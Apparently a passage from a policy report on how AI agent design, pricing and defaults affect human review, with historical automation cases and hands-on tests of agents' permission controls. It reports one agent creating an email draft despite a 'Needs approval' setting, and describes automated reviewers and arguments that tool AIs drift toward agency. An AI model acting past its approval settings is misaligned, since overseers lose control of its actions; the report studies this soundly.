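error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error × share of that cost the firm bears > cost of review

In an illustrative example, an agent handles insurance claims and gets 4% of them wrong, and each error costs $1,000. A reviewer costs $10 per claim and catches half the errors. If the firm bears the whole loss, review saves 0.04 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $20 per claim, twice the reviewer's cost. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

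| Situation | Loss that review saves the firm, per claim | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20.00 | Yes |
| Reviewer catches 14% of errors | $5.60 | No |
| Firm bears 40% of the loss | $8.00 | No |
| Agent's error rate falls to 1% | $5.00 | No |

The firm drops the reviewer in each of the last three rows, but for different reasons. With a 1% error rate, the agent is accurate enough that checking every claim is wasteful, which is the capability explanation. When the firm bears 40% of the loss, review still prevents $20 of harm per claim and costs $10. The firm saves $2 per claim by dropping it, but the people who bear the rest of the loss are $12 worse off. Someone who knew only that the firm had stopped reviewing claims couldn't tell which case it was.

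Product design matters most when the catch rate falls. The agent makes as many errors as before, but the reviewer finds fewer of them, perhaps because the screen hides the relevant document or because there are too many claims to read. Researchers can measure catch rates in experiments with planted errors, but a firm seldom knows its own catch rate and sees only how many claims its reviewers approve. A reviewer who catches half the errors and never rejects a correct claim approves 98% of claims, and one who catches 14% approves 99.4%. The first reviewer's work is worth twice what it costs and the second's a little over half, yet their approval rates are almost the same. A developer can therefore make human review uneconomic just by making it hard to do well, and the firm may conclude that its reviewers were never much use.

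Dropping most review can also be sensible. Suppose the software can identify a fifth of the claims that contain four-fifths of the errors. The error rate is then 16% in that group and 1% among the rest, so review saves $80 per claim in the first group and $5 in the second, before subtracting the $10 cost of each review. For every 100 claims, the firm gains $1,000 by reviewing all of them rather than none, and $1,400 by reviewing only the risky fifth. This depends on the software sorting the claims correctly, since nobody will check for errors in the other group.

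### What the seller charges for

A developer's interest in keeping people involved also depends on what it bills for. Under per-user pricing, it earns more when more people use the software. Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, pointed out in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* (December 2024) that this is a problem for older software firms. The better their AI works, the fewer call-centre staff their customers need, and the fewer licences they sell. Sierra was criticising its competitors, but the reasoning holds for any firm that can charge only by the user.

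*Agentforce Pricing*, from the customer-management software company Salesforce, lists an AI add-on for employees at $125 per user per month and a customer-facing "Help Agent" at $2 per resolution. If the Help Agent replaced a support worker who used the add-on and closed 400 cases a month, Salesforce would gain $800 a month and lose $125 plus the fee for the worker's basic licence. Salesforce has also made the switch easier through a "Flex Agreement", which, according to the technology news site Techzine, lets customers move spending between human employees and digital workers. A seller with both kinds of product therefore has much less reason to protect the number of human users than Sierra's argument implies.

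Charging by the amount of computing used gives the seller a reason to want more use of the AI, whether or not people are involved. A programmer who asks for five versions of a fix and rejects four brings in more revenue than one who accepts the first. An approval step earns the seller nothing, but it reduces revenue only if it slows or stops the work. Caro-Burnett cites Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2026 that an employer should worry if an engineer earning $500,000 a year uses less than $250,000 worth of AI tokens, the units of text in which developers meter computing. This is a seller's view of how much AI people should use, and Huang's example still includes an employed engineer.

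Salesforce (2025) introduced a price of $0.10 per action and kept its existing option of $2 per conversation. Looking up an order takes two actions and costs $0.20. The current price list has no exemption for cases that a person later takes over, so under both plans a handover does not appear to change what Salesforce earns.

The incentive changes when the seller charges per completed case. Three companies publish terms that show how a handover to a person affects the bill. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains what Intercom counts as success for its agent, Fin. Martin, who questioned a Salesforce executive, gives the exact rules for Salesforce's Help Agent in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

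| What happens | Intercom Fin | Salesforce Help Agent | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent resolves the case | $0.99 | $2 | Price agreed with each client |
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | No charge | No charge, unless the customer's last feedback is explicitly positive | No charge "in most cases" |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves without comment | $0.99 | $2, after at least two turns of messages | Depends on the agreed criteria |

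All three generally charge nothing when a customer insists on a person. This protects buyers from paying twice for one case, but the seller loses its whole fee when a human takes over. Salesforce reports that its AI agents resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A client with 100,000 inquiries a month and the same success rate would pay $140,000, and each further percentage point would bring Salesforce another $2,000. Salesforce can earn that by improving the answers or by making a person harder to reach.

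The second route is possible because a customer who gives up in disgust can go silent just like one who got what they needed. Martin asked what happens if someone closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and the executive replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". Intercom refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and its agent hands over without charge when it detects frustration. But Intercom also charges for some conversations that are hard to call successes. If a customer asks for a person, Fin can be set to collect some information first, and if the customer then goes quiet, the conversation counts as resolved.

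These terms create an incentive, but they aren't evidence that any seller has acted on it. Payment by outcome also doesn't have to penalise human involvement. Intercom charges the same $0.99 if the client has set up a procedure that ends by passing the case to an employee. For example, Fin could collect the details of a refund request and leave the decision to a clerk, and Intercom would earn as much as if Fin had settled the request alone. A handover under a general escalation rule is free, so two handovers that look identical to the customer can cost the client different amounts. A client who wants a planned checkpoint pays for both the agent and the clerk.

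The fee also gives the seller little incentive to prevent expensive mistakes. A seller that loses its $2 fee when a case goes wrong bears 0.2% of a $1,000 loss, unless the contract makes it liable for more. If it had to pay the $10 reviewer itself, review would save it four cents per case. It loses the $2 only if the customer complains or asks for help, and a customer who has received a confident wrong answer may not do so until much later. The risk of losing the client is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on the client finding out about the mistakes.

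Pricing also depends on autonomy. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) argues that charging by outcome works only if the software is highly autonomous and clearly produced the result. Otherwise the software is a tool, which is sold by usage or per user. This fits the products above, but it means that a link between outcome pricing and fewer human checkpoints wouldn't show which caused the other. The sales pitch is less ambiguous. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* describes the plan as a way to demonstrate returns by comparing the cost of digital and human labour. A buyer who makes that comparison is already considering replacing staff with software, but could still use the saving to handle more cases with the same staff.

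### Can a tool stay a tool?

If autonomous products always outcompete advisory ones, developers have little choice about design. Writers on AI safety argued about this years before companies sold AI agents for customer service. They asked whether AI much more capable than people would be safer if it only gave advice.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group on AI risk for neglecting the option of building AI as a tool rather than an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool then explains the action to the user, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driver to choose one. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so Karnofsky expected that advanced AI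 could work this way too. On this view, developers can choose whether to make an AI autonomous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software doesn't work like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix without asking permission. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the far larger number that don't. Yudkowsky's explanation is that human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. Firms face a specific case of this trade-off when they decide whether to keep a human reviewer.

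Yudkowsky also doubted that advice is safe just because a person has to act on it. Suppose an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People have full authority over the decision, but they may have no way to check the prediction. They can then only take the recommendation on trust or reject it, and their catch rate is near zero.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the most developed economic case against tools. Part of the case is about speed. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process still takes eleven minutes, and the person accounts for 91% of that time. However fast the AI gets, the process can never become more than twice as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more a firm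 gains by removing the person, perhaps even if the AI alone makes somewhat worse decisions.

Gwern also argues that people eventually stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The reviewer calculation above left out any harm reviewers might do. If the claims reviewer also overturned 1% of the agent's correct decisions, and each of those errors cost $1,000, the errors would cost $9.60 per claim and leave review worth $10.40, barely more than its price.

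The rest of the essay argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and see the results of its actions, while a tool has to learn from what people give it. Gwern's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human players' moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may well recommend using the AI itself to carry it out. For example, a programmer who asks for the cheapest way to fix fifty small bugs could reasonably be told to let the agent fix them.

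There are good replies to parts of this. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's own reading list, argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. A system that learns by acting can also be deployed only to give advice. AlphaGo needed to act in order to learn, but a firm could use the finished program only to suggest moves. Firms can also choose something between pure advice and full autonomy. For example, a trading program can buy and sell without approval, within strict limits on what it may trade and how much it may lose.

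Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure towards them to continue. So far the market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Companies that began with autocomplete and chatbots now sell agents alongside the older products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this shift to business sense and the wishes of users. If demand were the whole explanation, a developer that insisted on human approval would mostly lose customers to one that didn't.

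The competitive pressure to drop human review depends on the work. In chess and high-frequency trading, delay is damaging, results arrive quickly, and the player or firm bears its own losses, so it soon becomes obvious when a person is only slowing things down. A firm that pays for its own $1,000 errors and has a reviewer who catches half of them would lose money by dropping the reviewer, unless waiting for the review cost it more than $10 per claim. The pressure is just as strong when customers or strangers bear the losses, but then a firm that drops its reviewers can win on price while causing more harm than it saves.

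## Historical cases: did the design of earlier machines decide who was replaced?

The models above predict when a firm will drop its workers or its reviewers, but AI agents are too new for anyone to have observed the whole process, so this section looks at older machines. In the five cases below, people could choose between machines, or between ways of using the same machine, that left different amounts of work and authority to humans.

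### Machine tools: who writes the program?

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into parts. Until the 1940s, skilled machinists guided most of them with cranks and levers. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating these tools that appeared within a few years of each other.

General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical copies. With numerical control, a programmer translated the cutting tool's path from the engineering drawing into coded instructions, so no machinist had to make a first part. John Parsons, a US Air Force subcontractor, sold the Air Force the idea in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed a working machine in 1952.

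Both designs automated making copies of a part, so both threatened some machinists' jobs. With record-playback, though, a machinist still provided the instructions, so it would probably have done more to protect machinists' authority than the number of them employed.

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly because it gave them more control over production. An engineer who played a key part in both of GE's projects told him that record-playback left control of speeds and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". GE's engineers had begun their automation project in secret, soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history.

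Much of the case against this explanation comes from Noble's own essay. The Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that a tool had to cut along four or five axes, and neither record-playback nor manual methods could make them. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on templates and fixtures. The Air Force spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 machines in contractors' factories. Managers may well have wanted control over the shop floor, but even without that motive, these reasons would have been enough to favor numerical control for aircraft parts.

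Record-playback would have suited small workshops that made simpler parts, because it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch and needed no computer or mathematician. But they never got the chance to buy it. One version disappeared when a leading maker of numerical control bought the company that had developed it. So outside the aircraft industry, the two methods never competed fairly.

Military funding also shaped the machines that did reach the market, an example of path dependence. The Air Force pushed a programming language that required large computers and expert programmers, which, according to Noble, held back simpler languages for a decade. Japanese toolmakers had different customers. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) explains that American machines used sensors to measure the position of the cutting edge, while Japanese designs of the 1960s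 had no such sensors and relied on the tool moving correctly. The Japanese machines were much cheaper and precise enough for other industries, though at first not for aircraft.

Boustan and colleagues estimated how jobs changed in seven US metalworking industries from 1968 to 2009 as computerised tools spread. They measured each industry's exposure by combining the mix of tools it used in 1958 with the speed at which foreign makers of each type of tool switched to computerised versions. An industry that used many lathes, for example, was exposed early. A rise of ten percentage points in exposure was associated with 7% fewer production workers but 25% more employment overall. Most of the gain went to college graduates, while employment of people with only a high-school education fell by 7%. Union employment grew and non-union employment shrank.

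These figures measure exposure to the new tools, because no data exist on how many each industry used. They also can't show whether production workers would have done better under record-playback, since no industry adopted it widely. A 1968 British study that Noble cites suggests they might have. It found that machinists kept their usual pay scale and control of the whole process only where firms used record-playback or plugboards, another simple method of programming. However, the study found only six record-playback machines.

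Numerical control gave managers less control over workers than some had hoped. Tools wore down and programs contained errors, so firms that put unskilled people on the machines soon had to replace them with skilled ones. Operators could also turn a dial to slow the machine, and Noble found workshops where every dial was set to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers programmed the machines to run at 130% to compensate. Others locked the dials, then had trouble producing usable parts because operators had also been using the dials to correct problems.

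By the late 1970s, newer machines with built-in computers let people edit programs on the shop floor. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers were allowed to. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, with the same types of machine and similar products, operators routinely rewrote programs to suit themselves, and a programmer approved each corrected version before it went into the permanent library. The factory had a powerful local union with a formal say over new technology, and Noble calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. The case shows that operators could edit programs on these machines, but most factories had no such union.

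*The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984), from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reaches a similar view. Its researchers visited seven small American metalworking shops and saw early forms of practices that gave machinists more control, such as letting them program their own machines. They thought these practices could be extended until they conflicted with the owners' wish to run production centrally.

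Observers disputed how typical such shops were. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die computing company, wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where an experienced machinist usually remained in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, which suggests that Kuttner's figure was much too high. But Fallows also doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers, and noted that the smallest shops were gaining share.

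### Farms after the braceros left

Buyers of machine tools chose a design while they still had plenty of machinists. American fruit and vegetable growers, by contrast, lost many of their workers first, when the government ended the bracero programme in 1964 to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. Under the programme, which began in 1942, Mexican labourers came to US farms on short contracts, almost half a million a year at its height.

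Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether this worked. They grouped states by the Mexican share of their seasonal farm labour in 1955, and compared wages and employment before and after the bracero programme ended. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas. Other states had fewer braceros or none.

In a state where braceros had been 30% of the farm workforce, the economists' model predicts that losing them would have raised wages by about 12% if growers had kept the same equipment, technology and crops. If growers could only buy more of the equipment they already used, wages would have risen by about 3%. Both predictions are inconsistent with the data. Wages in the most exposed states rose no faster than elsewhere, and the number of American seasonal workers didn't detectably increase. Clemens,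 Lewis and Postel also find no measurable effect on the labour market in the published version (2018).

What growers did instead seems to have depended on whether they could buy a machine.

| Crop | Could a machine replace the labour? | Production after 1964, relative to less exposed states |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes and cotton | Yes | Modest, short-lived fall |
| Sugar beets | Partly | Larger and longer fall |
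| Six other crops | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall in five of the six |

Tomatoes are the clearest example. A mechanical harvester had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought it. Californian growers adopted it rapidly once the braceros had gone. Growers in Ohio, whom the policy didn't affect, didn't switch so suddenly. The machine wasn't suitable for delicate tomatoes sold fresh, so its design limited who could use it even within one crop.

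Growers might have stopped defending the bracero programme because they already expected to mechanise, in which case the machine would have caused the programme's end. Clemens and colleagues checked votes in Congress and found that support collapsed only among representatives of states that didn't rely on braceros. They still describe the evidence on mechanisation as suggestive. Crops that machines can't pick differ from tomatoes and cotton in other ways, such as how quickly they spoil, and that could explain some of the fall in production.

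This case favours the explanation that customer demand drives automation. Growers' need for the harvester changed in 1965 without any change in its design. Engineers mattered earlier, by giving tomato growers an option that asparagus growers lacked. The harvester still needed workers. Early models carried a crew who sorted the tomatoes by hand, and electronic sorters took over much of that job in the 1970s.

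### Why telephone operators lasted so long

American callers in 1900 usually told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the two lines at a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, had invented the first automatic exchange in 1889. According to legend, the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. If so, he designed the exchange to remove a person who had too much control over his calls.

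AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, installed its first dial service in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why automation took so long. AT&T had money, knew about the technology and made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. For example, 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion possible connections. By the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and managers worried about running out of suitable young women to hire.

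Early automatic equipment wasn't good enough to replace telephone operators, but the larger obstacle was everything operators did besides connecting calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused customers. Even telephone numbers depended on a person listening, since callers in large cities gave the name of an exchange followed by four digits. AT&T couldn't use dials there until someone thought of printing letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the name.

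Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how this holds back automation. Suppose a telephone service consists of switching calls and one related task, such as billing, and costs $1.00 per unit before any savings. Automating either task saves 10 cents, and using matching methods for both saves 15 cents.

| What the company automates | Running cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Neither task | $0.85 |
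| Switching only | $0.90 |
| Both tasks | $0.65 |

Automating only the switchboard makes the service more expensive, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Automating both is worthwhile only if the savings cover the cost of new equipment, which they often didn't in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

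AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and more competition might have changed how quickly it automated. But regulators often let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which should have encouraged it to automate. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephone service, took just as long to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dialling at different times between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell abruptly, by 50% to 80%. Young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have a job, because employment grew in other work such as typing and food service. But ten years after the switch, the existing operators were less likely to be working than similar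 women elsewhere, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

When AT&T automated routine telephone connections, callers took over part of the operators' work by dialling for themselves. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. A firm might divide work between an AI agent and its staff in a similar way today. The remaining operators were older on average, which is consistent with their work being harder. But AT&T both developed the technology and employed the operators, so this case can't show whether an outside developer would have pushed it to automate faster.

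### Two pilots, three pilots or one

Until the 1980s, most large airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Some smaller jets already flew with only two pilots. Around 1980, manufacturers preparing a new generation of aircraft could either keep the engineer's seat or automate most of the monitoring and show any faults to the pilots.

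Airlines could save a salary on every flight by cutting the cockpit crew from three to two. The main US pilots' union wanted to keep the third crew member and threatened to stop work. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in July 1981 that adding a third person to the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet, wasn't justified on safety grounds. It also found that two people could safely fly the forthcoming Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Boeing then converted 767s already built with three-person cockpits.

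The Australian airline Ansett nevertheless took its 767s with a flight engineer's station, under an agreement with its unions, so two airlines could fly the same model with different numbers of people in the cockpit. Elsewhere the job disappeared gradually, as airlines retired the aircraft that needed a flight engineer. The task force had removed an obstacle to the smaller crew, but the new cockpits made it practical.

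The number of pilots is a poor guide to how much authority they have. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, and the Boeing 777, which followed in 1995, both need two pilots. To protect against human mistakes, Airbus designed the A320's computers to normally stop a pilot from banking too steeply or pulling up too sharply, however hard the pilot moves the controls. Boeing designed the 777 to resist such movements but let a pilot override the resistance with enough force, in case the computer is wrong about the situation.

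Boeing departed from its own approach with the 737 MAX. Software that relied on a single sensor could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing hadn't told pilots about it. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could switch off the system that moved the nose, but they had very little time to work out what was happening, so it was unclear whether they could realistically intervene.

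Manufacturers have since looked at reducing the crew again. One proposal would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and a more ambitious one would have a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2025 researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that even the first couldn't yet be shown to be as safe as having two at the controls, citing problems such as fatigue, a pilot falling ill unnoticed and the loss of cross-checking. US rules require at least two pilots on airline flights, and large passenger jets still fly with two. Airlines would save money with a smaller crew, as they did in 1981, but regulators haven't yet accepted the safety case.

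### Drivers who stopped watching the road

Car makers had no equivalent of the 1981 task force to settle the matter before they sold driver assistance. In the early 2010s Google had software that could drive on highways while a person supervised. Google lent cars with the software to employees, who had agreed to pay attention, and filmed them. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving business, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that some of them had napped, put on make-up and used their phones. Google abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that wouldn't need a driver.

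Tesla made the opposite choice when it released Autopilot in 2015 and held drivers responsible for supervising it. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update, after the road-safety regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla later added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more capable system, Full Self-Driving. General Motors offered a third design in 2017, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. Google's experience therefore showed that asking people to pay attention wasn't enough, but it didn't rule out effective supervision.

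All three companies had software that still needed a person, so capability alone can't explain why their products differed. Their businesses probably mattered too. Tesla and General Motors sold cars to people who would be in the driver's seat anyway, so they could charge for imperfect driver assistance immediately. Google sold no cars and could wait. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

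Google chose a driverless design because people supervised driver assistance badly. That design could also replace paid drivers, since a driverless taxi does their work, whereas driver assistance in a private car replaces nobody's job. Waymo still employs remote staff who advise a car when its software has low confidence about how to proceed, which is closer to escalation than to a fixed checkpoint.

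The two companies' products have since become more alike. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one in the car. Tesla had sold supervised driving for a decade, but it moved towards removing the supervisor once it sold rides. That fits the idea that what a company charges for affects how much human involvement it keeps, though Tesla's software had also improved a great deal by then.

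### What the cases can and can't establish

Design changed what people could do in every case. Growers had no lettuce harvester to buy, and airlines couldn't safely remove the flight engineer from a cockpit that needed one. But the same or similar machines led to different outcomes. Lynn and Kongsberg gave operators different powers over the same types of machine, and Ansett kept a job that other airlines cut. These comparisons are more informative than the history of any single invention because they hold most of the technology constant. They suggest that developers' choices set limits, and that employers, unions and regulators decide much of what happens within those limits.

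Employment and human control also changed separately in these cases, so a study of employment alone would have missed the effects on control. Numerical control reduced production work but left operators with more influence than managers had intended. Airbus and Boeing gave pilots different levels of authority but did not change the number of pilots.

A different choice of cases could easily make design look more powerful than it does here. Record-playback is famous because a historian looked for an alternative that management had rejected. Historians rarely write books about rejected designs that were simply worse, and many machines probably never had a serious rival. The starting case also affects which explanation seems strongest. Starting from the tomato harvester would suggest that labour shortages drive automation, while starting from the telephone would draw attention to how slowly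 organisations change. Even the five cases used here favour disputes that left good records.

A fairer test would list all the machines an industry considered over some period and record the alternatives to each before looking at what happened to the workers. Without such a list, the cases can show that design sometimes affects who keeps a job or the power to intervene, but not how often.

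## Inspection of current products: permissions, defaults and legal duties

Anyone can examine a current AI product by opening its settings, giving it a task and noting when it prompts for permission, whereas historians had to reconstruct the choices behind older machines from archives and interviews. Inspection can show what a developer built and what the default settings are, but not how firms use those settings, since one firm may keep every approval prompt and another may turn them all off.

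### Five agents, tested by hand

Michael and Roesner tested five agents from two companies in May and June 2026. The two from Anthropic were the Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer. The three from OpenAI were Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They set up each agent with a new account and, where they could, gave it a small permission, such as access to a folder or to a Gmail account created for the test. They then requested tasks under every available setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the agent had lost its access.

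ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that involved a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the prompts or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they found no permissions to set for the remote browser, and ChatGPT freely used it to open Gmail. OpenAI offered both designs at the same time, so the difference is hard to attribute to its models' capabilities.

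With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as one that required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm because nobody receives it, but the user had chosen to approve these actions, and only blocking the tool would guarantee that none happened without approval. Someone who read only the settings page would have wrongly concluded that a person always approved such actions.

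Cowork had a related fault. A new session started without the permissions of earlier ones, but an old session could still read or delete the same files if the user reopened it. Codex was more transparent. Its AI reviewer had its own switch, which was off by default at the time, though turning it on applied the reviewer to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to either prompt users often or rely on automated review that users can barely see or control. They examined five agents from two companies, which is a small basis for a claim about the whole market. The products are closed-source, so the researchers inferred the mechanisms from the agents' behaviour.

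Their survey of 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from academic papers, shows what else developers could build. Twelve of the systems save users from writing detailed rules, for example by accepting plain language. Eleven define permissions formally so that software can check them. Twelve enforce decisions through ordinary code or a person's answer, so the outcome doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. If a system accepted plain language and enforced decisions through ordinary code, the owner of the online shop could write that an agent may draft refund emails but never send them, and the software would turn that into a rule.

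None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three aims, and the survey doesn't show that customers would accept any of them. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, a feature most of the commercial agents have. Still, developers evidently have options besides constant prompts and an opaque reviewer.

### Do more autonomous products offer more control?

Caro-Burnett compared many more products, but relied on their documentation. On May 7 and 8, 2026, he collected documents on 35 products and types of deployment, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score each product or type from 0 to 1 on 16 features. Eight features, such as planning and the ability to continue in the background, make up an index of autonomy, and the other eight, such as logs and ways to intervene, an index of interface richness.

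| Product or type | Autonomy | Interface richness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini chat (Google) | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Harvey, an assistant for lawyers | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Medical documentation AI | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Open Interpreter, an open-source prototype | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The correlation between the two indices is 0.55 across all 35 entries and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. This is reassuring at face value, because it suggests that developers add controls as they add autonomy.

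But the 0.90 correlation mostly reflects the gap between simple chatbots and the other products. Four of the 14 products are chatbots that score low on both indices. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.46, and it falls to roughly zero if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also removed. The remaining nine products all have fairly high scores, so a correlation among them would be hard to detect. Even so, the data provide no evidence that the most autonomous agents have better controls than slightly less autonomous ones.

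The method has other weaknesses. Caro-Burnett picked the entries by hand to illustrate variety, so the correlations describe his selection and not the market. Some features count towards both indices, which would produce a correlation even if the indices were otherwise unrelated. Features that the documentation doesn't mention score zero, so a poorly documented product looks like a simple one. GPT-5.5 scored its own developer's products, including Codex, which received the highest interface score of the 14. Codex may deserve that score, but the results would be more convincing if people or another company's model had reproduced them. Others can try to do so because Caro-Burnett has published the component scores and the evidence for them.

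The autonomy index also records only what a product permits. Claude Code scored 0.90 in May, when its users could already choose automated review. Anthropic made automated review the default in August. That wouldn't change the score, although it changed how the product worked for everyone who never opened the settings.

### Products built for working together

Some of the scored products give people plenty of control but do less on their own. All seven specialised commercial entries score above 0.76 for interface richness, but their autonomy scores range from 0.41 to 0.82, with Harvey and the medical documentation tools in the lower part of that range. Microsoft sells both more and less autonomous products. Its Copilot for office work scores 0.49 for autonomy, and agents made with its Copilot Studio score 0.82.

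Developers can therefore sell products that leave much of the work to a person. This doesn't show that they do so out of concern for workers or oversight, since customers in law and medicine may demand more control because mistakes there are expensive for the client. Several of the entries, including medical documentation AI, are broad types rather than particular products.

A company that is reducing approval prompts may still add human checkpoints elsewhere. Anthropic's (2026) release notes for Claude Code list several from September and October. Users of the VS Code editor got buttons to accept or reject each change within a proposed edit. In Slack, Claude began asking a person to allow or deny certain actions that it had previously refused. Anthropic also reordered waiting prompts so that a new one no longer covers the one a person is reading, a small change that affects whether they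 can realistically review the request.

### How Claude Code changed its default

Anthropic introduced automated review in Claude Code as "auto mode", which it presented as a middle ground between approving every file write and skipping permission checks. It first offered the feature to Team customers, who had to switch it on. Auto mode became the default about five months later, and then spread to more customers and products.

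| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 23–27 | Automated review becomes available as an option | Team plans first |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| September 28 | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code | Every plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | Start of rollout as the default in most other Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |

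In the August 7 announcement, Anthropic justified the change partly by its own tests, in which the automated reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. It also wrote that fewer interruptions would make its newer models more practical to leave running for hours. This second reason combines the two explanations this report tries to separate, better models and product design. Better models made long unattended tasks possible, and Anthropic then changed the design so that customers would run them.

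People who had already chosen a different starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In Claude Code, this exemption from the new default lasted about six weeks. In the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

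Researchers could use this staggered rollout to compare customers with and without the new default, but only for about five weeks, from August 14 to September 19, before other changes began to interfere. On September 19, Anthropic stopped charging Enterprise customers for the reviewing model by default. Three days later, it changed the default model on Pro and some Team plans from Sonnet to the more powerful Opus. The release that extended automated review to Enterprise customers also introduced a new version of Sonnet.

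In October, Anthropic reversed a move away from human approval by putting some scripted runs back into Manual mode. In scripted runs, a program starts Claude Code and nobody is watching. With no person to ask, Claude Code now blocks any action in these runs that needs approval, unless the customer's rules or software approve it.

### What the automated reviewer checks

Automated review in Claude Code does not cover every action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or organisation has written. It then allows most edits to files in the project folder without approval from a person or the reviewing model. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, and Claude Code blocks the action if that model returns no decision.

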